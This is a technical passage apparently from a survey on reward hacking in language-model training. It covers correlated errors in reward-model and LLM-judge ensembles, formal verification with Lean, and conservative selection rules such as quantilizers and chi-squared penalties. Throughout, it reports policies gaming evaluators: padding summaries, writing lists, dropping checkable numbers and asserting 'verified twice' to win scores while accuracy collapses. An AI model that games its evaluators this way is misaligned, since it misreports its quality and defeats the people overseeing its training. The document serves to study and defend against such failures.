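- The assistant wrote lists. About 8% of the answers in the human data contained one, whether raters had preferred the answer or rejected it. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
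- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false.

Some of these behaviors began as weak patterns in the data. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, and every reward model learned to reward length. None had been trained on summaries as long as the ones the policy eventually wrote, and all extrapolated the pattern in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data.

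No rule for combining scores can detect an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose five reward models all favor tidy solutions to the counting problem, and each gives 0.9 to solutions ending in 500, the wrong answer, and 0.8 to those ending in 400. The mean, median and minimum for the wrong answer are all 0.9, and the standard deviation is zero, so there is no disagreement to penalize. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement carries information about errors specific to one evaluator, but not about those they all share.

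### The limit of a very large ensemble

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study ensembles of reward models that are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs of the same recipe. They assume that training finds the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. They prove that as the ensemble grows, the true quality of a policy trained on the mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the recipe's average evaluator. This is the ideal result if that average equals true quality, but if the average is biased, adding more evaluators does not remove the bias.

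The proof has two parts. The mean of m independent evaluators typically differs from their long-run average by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so quadrupling the number of evaluators halves the difference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues then show that when two scoring functions are close on the original policy's answers, the policies trained on them have similar true quality, with a gap of at most a constant times the distance between the scores. That constant can be enormous when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is small. For scores between −1 and 1, its worst-case value is about 7 when β is 1 and about 5 billion when β is 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual convergence but doesn't establish how many evaluators would be enough.

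In the counting problem, suppose evaluators trained with the same recipe score the wrong answer 0.1 above the right one on average, but one of them scores it 0.4 above. With β at 0.1, a policy that starts with a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer ends at 86% if it trains on that evaluator alone. Training on a large ensemble lowers this to 23%, because the ensemble's average gap is about 0.1. Adding a thousand more evaluators from the same recipe would not lower it further, because the average gap would stay the same.

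An ensemble mainly weakens the second step of the four-step argument. Search no longer favours a branch just because one evaluator overrated it, but it still selects branches that the members overrate because of a shared error. The third step is unaffected, because training reproduces whatever the combined score selects. The fourth is also unaffected, because every member is inside the loop and none compares the answer with anything outside it.

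### A jury with the same doubts

Evaluators from different companies may be less likely to share errors than five versions of one network. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used a jury of five language models to reward a model during training on trivia questions. The model received 1 point for an answer the jury accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". They made the jury strict because training with lenient judges had led models to answer every question.

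The training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that the model already answered correctly. The judges' majority vote rejected ten or eleven of these answers. On questions that had not appeared in training, a Qwen model then refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had named correctly before, and a Llama model 95%. Four of the judges, used one at a time, had caused losses of 53% to 82% in Qwen and 89% to 98% in Llama, so the vote gave no protection. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

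These errors underrate correct answers, the opposite of the overrating that reward hacking exploits. The minimum and the penalized mean cannot correct them, because they can only lower a score. A developer who makes an ensemble more cautious to guard against overrated answers may therefore teach the policy to avoid a whole category of correct ones.

### Training against a crowd

Optimistic errors can be just as widely shared among language models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without an answer key. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator, after reading it, would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost the same as when the reward was based on the true answers.

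When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or asserting that it was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator tended to rate them as correct.

Rentschler and Roberts then added three evaluators from other developers, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, and kept their parameters fixed. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities of "Yes", which already penalizes disagreement fairly heavily. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 29%, whereas the plain mean of the probabilities is 68%. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had before. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored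 highly even when the solution was wrong.

Giving a single evaluator a few true answers helped more than adding three evaluators. In another run, Rentschler and Roberts used one evaluator and showed it the true answer to 10% of the training questions, and accuracy stayed stable. With true answers to only 1% of the questions, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. The experiment used one small model and easy problems, so it is unclear what share of known answers harder subjects would require.

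## Why evaluators must fail in different ways

Most of Rentschler and Roberts's four evaluators accepted the same bad reasoning. A short calculation shows how quickly such correlated errors reduce the benefit of a larger panel.

Suppose J evaluators score a branch, each with an error of variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two evaluators. The variance of the summed errors contains J terms equal to σ² and J(J − 1) covariance terms that average ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by J and its variance by J², so the average error has variance

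σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

With independent errors this would be σ²/J. A correlated panel is therefore worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators, which is its effective number of votes. If new members are as correlated as the old ones, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Average correlation | 5 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 100 | none |
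| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the shrinkage example, five independent evaluators raised the share of a score advantage that was real from 25% to 63%. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.4, five evaluators raise it to only 39%, and an unlimited number would raise it to 45%.

### A panel of nine language models

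*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of statements, the models had to decide whether the first statement implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

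Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. They gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. A developer who trained only on unanimous labels would still reinforce these mistakes.

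Ambiguous items, on which a judge can disagree with most people without being wrong, explain little of the result. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with definite right answers, which asked the judges to pick the better of two replies. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Among cleverer ways of weighting the panel's votes, the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

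These correlations compare errors on different items, but the errors that matter for search favour some answers to a question over others.

### What agreement leaves hidden

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, published in August 2026, analyses exactly those errors. In its simplest case, evaluator j's error on a branch is c + uⱼ, where c is common to the whole panel and uⱼ belongs to that evaluator alone. The average error then has variance

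Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the J scores around their mean, is

Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

The common error c is missing from the second formula because it shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose five evaluators have a common error with a variance of 1 and separate errors with a variance of 0.1. Their disagreement is 0.08, but the variance of their average error is 1.02. Swapping the two variances raises disagreement to 0.8 and lowers the variance of the average error to 0.3, so the average score is more accurate even though the evaluators disagree ten times as much.

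Collecting more scores can't reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose every reward model in a panel gives 0.9 to a tidy solution. The solution's true quality could be 0.2, with every model overrating it by 0.7, or it could be 0.9, with no error. Adding any amount h to a branch's quality and subtracting h from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no statistic calculated from them, including their mean, disagreement and correlations, can separate the two cases. A developer needs either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about what the errors look like.

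If a developer estimates each evaluator's error by subtracting a stronger judge's score, any noise in that score enters every estimate and looks like an error the evaluators share. By this kind of comparison, four reward models from three families provided the equivalent of about 1.5 independent votes, but some of the apparent overlap may have come from the judge. Using two reference measures with independent errors would solve the problem, because multiplying the error estimates from the two references and averaging the products cancels the references' noise.

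### How much a search can lose

Let z be the panel's average error on a candidate and v its variance, and suppose the search keeps the highest-scoring of K candidates. If large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v, then for any positive λ,

E[max z] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[max z] ≤ √(2v log K).

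The search may choose a candidate with a larger error over the one with the highest quality. The chosen candidate has the higher score, so its quality is lower by at most the difference between the two errors. That difference can't exceed the largest error minus the smallest, so the expected loss of quality is at most 2√(2v log K).

For nine evaluators whose individual errors have a variance of 1, this upper limit for a search of 100 candidates is 2.0 if the errors are independent and 4.1 at the correlation Kohli measured. Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises either limit by only 41%. The actual loss may be much smaller.

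The result requires scores on a common scale and a panel error that averages zero over the candidates for a question, apart from a constant that affects all of them equally. It also depends heavily on large errors being rare, which a small variance doesn't guarantee. A panel could be exactly right on 999 candidates in 1,000 and overrate the remaining one by a full point. The variance of its error would be only 0.001, so for a search of 5,000 candidates the formula would give an overstatement of at most 0.13. But the search would have a 99% chance of finding at least one candidate overrated by a full point.

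An adaptive search, which uses earlier scores to choose its next candidate, is more likely to violate these assumptions. The limits still hold if, given all earlier candidates and scores, the next candidate's error averages zero and large errors remain as rare as before. But if tidy solutions have scored well, the search will propose more of them, and if the whole panel overrates tidiness, the next error will be positive on average. Training a policy on the winners shifts the candidates in the same direction each round, and the guarantee does not cover a policy and evaluators that keep changing in response to each other.

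### Looking for evaluators with different errors

Changing the random seed is a simple way to vary an evaluator, and it works better when the seed is changed before pretraining than after. Many developers instead combine models from different companies, but this made little difference among Kohli's judges. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

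*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a stronger effect of shared origins. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they had the same developer or base architecture. Models that were more accurate overall also chose the same wrong answer more often. Newer judges may therefore make fewer errors than Kohli's panel, but those errors may not be more independent.

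Giving the judges different instructions doesn't help much. Rewording their prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to their replies left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the effective votes to 1.94.

Even a different kind of learned evaluator may have the same weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialised "decision models" at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, one of the decision models. Like Jev, they also tended to give lower grades than human raters. This may be because the judges all apply the criteria too literally, or because the human raters follow conventions that the criteria don't mention.

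### Asking the same question in other words

A developer can also vary the question. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword each training question without changing its meaning. The policy answered each version eight times, and the majority answer to one version served as the label for the other. If one wording misleads the policy, the other may expose the mistake.

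On the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, this method stayed stable, while ordinary majority-vote training collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 50.2% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 46.8% after majority-vote training and 47.0% after training on true answers. But rewording also doubles the number of questions. When Zhang and colleagues used majority votes on the original and reworded questions together, the model scored 48.0%, so exchanging labels accounts for only part of the gain.

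On another set of about 14,000 problems, training with reworded questions still collapsed. The same policy votes on both the original and reworded questions, so a misconception that doesn't depend on the wording can win both votes. For example, a policy that answers 0 to everything would earn full reward.

The second form of Co-rewarding takes its votes from a slowly changing copy of the policy. At each step, the copy moves towards the current policy, by 1% of the distance at first and 0.01% by the end, so a new shortcut in the policy doesn't affect the votes immediately. This version stayed stable on both datasets. After training on the larger one, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 91.9% on the school problems in GSM8K, compared with 75.9% for the reworded-question version and 64.1% for ordinary votes. The delay protects against errors that appear during training, but a wrong answer that the original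 model already gave most often can still win the vote.

### Votes that need a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the policy answer each question eight times and rewards the most frequent answer only after a formal proof confirms it. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step. One language model translates the question and answer into a formal statement, a second checks that the translation preserves the meaning, and a third tries up to 16 times to write a proof.

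If Lean accepts a proof, every reply that gave the proposed answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. A failed attempt doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the translation may have failed or the proof may have been too hard to find. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a fallback called ResZero, which withholds positive reward from the unproven majority and compares the remaining replies with one another.

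Let m be the share of replies that gave the proposed answer. For each dissenting reply, let z be the fraction of the other dissenters that gave the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of z. The rewards are

- for the proposed answer: −km + km²
- for a dissenting answer: m(z − z̄) + km²

with k set to 0.01. They always add up to zero. Suppose four replies give the proposed answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. The rewards are −0.0025, 0.086 and −0.248. After group-based training divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.4. The fallback therefore mainly promotes the second most popular answer and suppresses the least popular, with no evidence that either deserves it. If seven replies agree and one dissents, the dissenter has an advantage of about +2.6. If all eight agree, every reward is zero, so the failed proof stops the answer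 from gaining further probability but doesn't reduce it.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on the MATH problems. The table gives average scores across nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability.

| Model | Majority vote | Language-model judge | JURY-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9% | 30.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
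| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 41.6% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL did about as well as training on true answers. Removing the fallback, so that a failed proof earned no reward, lowered the averages by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

Another comparison suggests caution about differences of this size. One variant rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. By the paper's definitions, this reward is the same as that of plain majority voting, yet the variant scored 34.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and plain voting scored 41.4%. The gap presumably comes from something other than the reward, such as chance differences in when a run collapses. The stronger evidence for JURY-RL is that its accuracy on validation problems kept improving while other methods without answer keys stalled or collapsed.

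The whole procedure still made mistakes. Of the proposals it accepted on the training questions, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. It accepted 88.0% of the right proposals, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the false acceptances to the translation, not to Lean. In the counting problem, a faulty translation might define the answer as the number of multiples of 2 plus the number of multiples of 3, and Lean would correctly confirm that this sum is 500.

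### Ten thousand agents and an exact checker

When the formal statement is right, a developer can search as heavily as the budget allows. A larger search produces more false proofs, but Lean rejects them all.

One of the largest such searches concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved in September that such a breakdown is possible. They took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

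No person could have read everything the agents wrote, and a learned evaluator that accepted even one false proof in a million might have ended the search on a convincing but wrong proof. With Lean, people mainly need to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI assigned them to separate groups of agents. The successful group worked on the versions that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and its proof relies on such a force. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts usually leave this force out because they assume it makes no difference. Some mathematicians might regard the force as a loophole, but the official wording explicitly permits it. The agents therefore solved the problem as written, and this wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense.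 It still shows that a heavy search will use whatever the formal statement allows, including parts that people had considered unimportant.

### The price of an outside check

Checking the Navier–Stokes proof took little work compared with finding it. Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra, although the internal model's real cost is unknown. But training needs a check for every question. In the JURY-RL experiments, a training step took about 100 seconds without verification, and Lean added 200 seconds when all the answers were new. A language-model judge added 80 seconds. The system stored its verdicts, so the extra time shrank as the policy began to repeat its answers.

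One check per question was enough. Verifying the two or three most popular answers barely changed the result, because when the most popular answer was wrong, the others usually were too. The most popular answer was wrong and another answer was right in only 5% to 9% of groups. The share of proposals that the system could prove rose from 53% to 71% during training.

Checks were available less often for difficult problems. The translation model produced a usable formal statement for 97% of problems in one standard collection but only 67% of those from the 2025 AIME competition. A failed translation triggers the fallback and doesn't directly reward a wrong answer, but it means the hardest problems get the least outside evidence.

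A developer who can't check every verdict can check a random sample. If a fraction s of verdicts is wrong, n random checks find at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For the unanimous verdicts of Kohli's judges, 32 checks would have given a 95% chance of finding an error. If one verdict in 1,000 were wrong, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks.

Sampling the branches that the search selected is much more efficient. In the "verified twice" example, only 1% of the policy's replies had the defect, but a search among 256 replies returned a defective one 92% of the time, so a developer who checked a single winner would probably have found it. Developers need to repeat these checks as training continues, because the policy may move towards errors that were rare at the last check.

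Proving that a panel has no serious shared error takes far more data than finding one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested a statistical guarantee on school mathematics, using 80 pairs of answers with known correctness. The estimated variance of the panel's error was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee was too loose to rule anything out. Reducing the allowance to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

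A program can check answers in mathematics but usually can't for open-ended prompts. For those, the same study kept two reward models from different families out of the panel to serve as references. Their rankings of the answers had a correlation of −0.21, so a developer would have reached quite different conclusions about the panel's errors depending on which one they used as the standard.

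## Conservative objectives and what they cost

A developer without an outside check can still limit how far search and training rely on the evaluator. A *conservative objective* is a training or selection rule that discounts high scores based on little evidence. A reward model trained on thousands of ordinary solutions will probably score another ordinary solution fairly accurately, but it may greatly overrate a strange one, and a large search tends to find strange ones.

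Some conservative rules keep the selected answers close to what the original policy usually writes. Others lower the scores of unfamiliar answers or select less greedily by score. All of them give up some good answers to protect against bad ones.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A *quantilizer* ranks the original policy's possible answers by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes its main guarantee, which is that choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as following the original policy.

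The proof takes two steps. Let P(y) be the original policy's probability for answer y. The quantilizer never picks an answer below the top fraction, and it multiplies the probability of those inside by at most 1/q, so its own probability Q(y) is at most P(y)/q. If H(y) is any harm an answer does, counted as zero or more, then

Σ Q(y)H(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(y)H(y).

The evaluator's scores don't appear in this bound, so it holds however wrong they are. Best-of-n has a similar bound. It can select an answer y only if at least one of the n draws produces y, which happens with probability at most n·P(y), so it multiplies the rate of any harm by at most n.

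In the "verified twice" example, 1% of the policy's replies are defective and score highest, and the 69% that are correct score next highest. The top quarter of replies by score is therefore 4% defective and 96% correct, about the same as with best-of-four. The top tenth is 10% defective, and the top hundredth is entirely defective.

Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher average proxy score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilization also protects true quality. Suppose true quality is the proxy score plus an unstated part that averages at least −k in human demonstrations of the task. If the unstated part is never positive, the quantilizer's average true quality is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit, this guarantee fails, because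 large unstated benefits in some demonstrations could offset large harms in others, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful ones.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so a fully optimized agent leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat full optimization on all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

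MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the limit on harm multiplies with each selection. If a search picks from the top half at each of ten steps, the limit for the whole answer is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the original rate. Three rounds of best-of-four training likewise allow a factor of 64. The protection lasts only if the developer measures every round against the original policy, not the latest one.

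### What a KL penalty fails to limit

Developers more often subtract a penalty from the average score, equal to the KL divergence multiplied by a weight β. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked much like stopping training early. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. A policy can therefore make a very rare answer thousands of times more likely with little penalty, as long as the answer stays rare.

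*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can make the penalty completely ineffective when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy then reaches the target on average while keeping its KL divergence within the limit.

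Suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x², for x ≥ 1. A policy could raise its average score by giving more probability to the highest-scoring answers.

| | Answers scoring above 1,000 | Answers scoring above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| New probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gain in average score | at least 10 | at least 10 |
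| KL divergence | 0.08 | 0.00015 |

The same gain in average score requires a smaller KL divergence when it comes from more extreme answers. In the last column, the policy writes 99,999 of every 100,000 replies exactly as before, so if the enormous scores are errors, its average score has risen sharply while its true quality has barely changed. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10 however extreme the answers were. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 would prevent both changes, because it raises no answer's probability more than tenfold.

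By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. But they expect real errors to depend on quality. Their negative result shows that harmful policies exist, but not that training would find them.

Their measurements suggest that current reward models are not heavy-tailed. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for the highest-scoring text. If 1% of replies had been the best text they found, the KL divergence would have been 13.35 and the average score would have risen by only about 0.02.

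A score with a fixed maximum rules out the unlimited version of this failure, but not ordinary reward hacking. With scores between 0 and 1, a KL penalty lets the odds between two answers change by a factor of up to e^(1/β). At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, that factor is e^1000, which is too large to be a practical limit.

### Lowering the scores themselves

A developer can also leave the search unchanged and train the evaluator to give lower scores to inputs unlike its training data. The idea matured in reinforcement learning from fixed records, where an agent learns from past decisions and can't try new ones. Ordinary Q-learning does badly there because it takes the maximum estimated value over all actions, including those that don't appear in the record, and no real reward corrects an overestimate. Conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method, adds a term to the training objective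 that lowers the values of actions the agent would choose and raises the values of actions in the record.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, carried this over to design problems, such as finding a better robot body from a fixed set of measured designs. They train a network f to predict the measured value y of each design x. During training, they also start from recorded designs and take 50 small steps in whatever direction raises the network's prediction. Designs found this way are the ones a later optimizer would probably exploit. The network then minimizes

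½ · average of (f(x) − y)² + α · (average f on found designs − average f on recorded designs).

To see what the second term does, imagine that the network could set its prediction for every design separately. Let D(x) be the share of the record made up of design x, and μ(x) its share of the found designs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f(x) = y − α · (μ(x)/D(x) − 1).

With α at 0.1, the prediction falls by 0.4 for a design that the optimizer visits five times as often as it appears in the record, and rises by 0.05 for one that it visits half as often as it appears. A real network shares parameters between designs, so correcting one prediction also changes the predictions for similar designs. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions and with a large enough α, the network's average prediction for the designs the optimizer finds is no higher than their true average.

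Across seven tasks, this method reached an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for the same optimizer on an ordinary network and 0.852 for the mean of an ensemble. The difference was largest where ordinary optimization failed. On a four-legged robot design task, the ordinary network led to designs scoring 0.293, although the record already contained one that scored 0.565. The conservative model did not help where ordinary optimization worked well. On a DNA-binding task, it scored 0.945 and the ordinary model scored 0.977, a difference within the noise.

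### Caution in best-of-n

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how unfamiliar each of a language model's answers is and subtract that from the answer's score. They train a small second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using only answers that the policy typically writes. The second network does well on answers of that kind and badly on others, so its error measures unfamiliarity. Curiosity methods in reinforcement learning do the opposite, using the same error to reward an agent for exploring.

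The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and searched among up to 512 answers. The second network was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy across all search sizes, then the accuracy with 512 answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
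| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The combined score nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model entirely and picking the most familiar answer worked best. That is good evidence that this reward model was misleading, but weaker evidence that discounting its scores is the right remedy.

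Formatting may account for part of the gain. The prompts asked for the final number in a set format, and familiar answers are more likely to use it. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer without the required ending from near the top of 1,000 candidates to near the bottom. In another, it moved a short, correct answer in the right format from near the bottom to first place. The MATH-500 accuracies are also far below what the same model reached in the Co-rewarding experiments, so many of the failures here may not have been due to poor reasoning.

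A more accurate second network made the method slightly worse. Larger versions reproduced the reward model's representations with about half the error of the small ones, but final accuracy was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the small ones. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that the larger networks also reproduced unfamiliar answers well, so their error no longer distinguished those answers from familiar ones.

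The confidence interval is a more traditional measure of doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) calculates an interval for each answer's reward, allowing for human raters of differing reliability, and selects the answer with the highest lower end. An answer at 0.8 ± 0.1 beats one at 0.9 ± 0.3. The expected loss compared with an ideal choice shrinks as one over the square root of the number of human comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and if it isn't, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true reward.

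### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

How much can an evaluator's errors cost when the policy moves away from its usual answers? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this with a quantity called *coverage*. For a target policy π and an original policy P, it is

C = Σ π(y)² / P(y),

the average ratio of new to old probability over the target policy's answers. If the original policy is right 10% of the time and the target gives only those right answers, every ratio is 10 and C is 10. A low C means that the original policy already covers the target well.

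Let ε² be the evaluator's average squared error on the original policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the evaluator's average error on the target's answers is at most √(Cε²). If ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.03 when C is 10 and 0.32 when C is 1,000. Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a loss below a quarter of √(Cε²), however many answers it samples.

Best-of-n can do much worse than the ideal rule. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on its loss is C/n + √(nε²). As n grows, the first term falls because the search is more likely to find good answers, and the second rises because it is also more likely to find overrated ones. Even the best n leaves a loss of around (Cε²)^(1/3). With C at 10 and ε at 0.001, that is about 0.02, compared with 0.003 for the ideal rule.

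Their remedy replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. In the heavy-tailed example, C is about 101 in both columns, so this penalty doesn't vanish as the answers become more extreme. It is also closely related to conservative objective models, where the average reduction on the found designs is α(C − 1) in the simplified formula above.

The policy that maximizes average score minus β times this divergence has a simple form:

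π(y) = P(y) · max{0, (S(y) − c)/β},

where S(y) is the proxy score and the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cutoff are never chosen. Above it, the multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1, no answer's probability rises by a factor of more than 1 + 1/β, which gives the same kind of protection as a quantilizer. At β = 0.1 the limit is 11, while a KL penalty would allow up to about 22,000.

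In the "verified twice" example, the two penalties lead to these chances of a correct answer:

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 97% |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | 84% |
| 0.001 | almost 0% | 0% |

The chi-squared penalty tolerates a wider range of settings, but it doesn't remove the need for a sensible one.

### Sampling more without getting worse

Huang and colleagues turn the formula into a selection rule called inference-time pessimism, which needs no training. The developer draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff c. The rule then goes through sampled answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it draws one more answer at random and returns that.

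In the example with β at 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.66. The rule accepts each correct answer with probability 41% and each defective one with probability 85%, and always rejects answers of 500. On average, it stops after 3.4 answers. A larger N makes the output follow the formula more closely but doesn't change the formula, whereas best-of-n becomes greedier with every extra sample.

The theorem bounds the loss, up to constants, by

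√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

for every sufficiently large N. The second term is the price of caution and the third is the price of trusting the evaluator. Setting β to ε/√C balances them and matches the best possible guarantee. Accuracy can still slip as N grows if it started out better than the theorem promises, but it can't fall below the bound.

In an experiment with the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, the benefit depended on the evaluator. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the unassisted policy, with up to 8,192 samples.

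| Reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented harm from the weakest evaluator and made little difference with the strongest. These figures favour the method, because the researchers report the best β for each case. Yu, Wu and Block criticize the method as too conservative because it penalizes every departure from the policy equally, whether or not the evaluator is likely to be wrong there.

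Softened best-of-n is simpler. It draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(κS), where κ sets how strongly it favors high values of S. At κ = 0 the choice is random, and as κ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Suppose a search draws 64 answers, of which 44 are correct, 19 end in 500 and one says "verified twice". Best-of-64 returns the defective "verified twice" answer. With κ at 10, the softened rule returns a correct answer 89% of the time.

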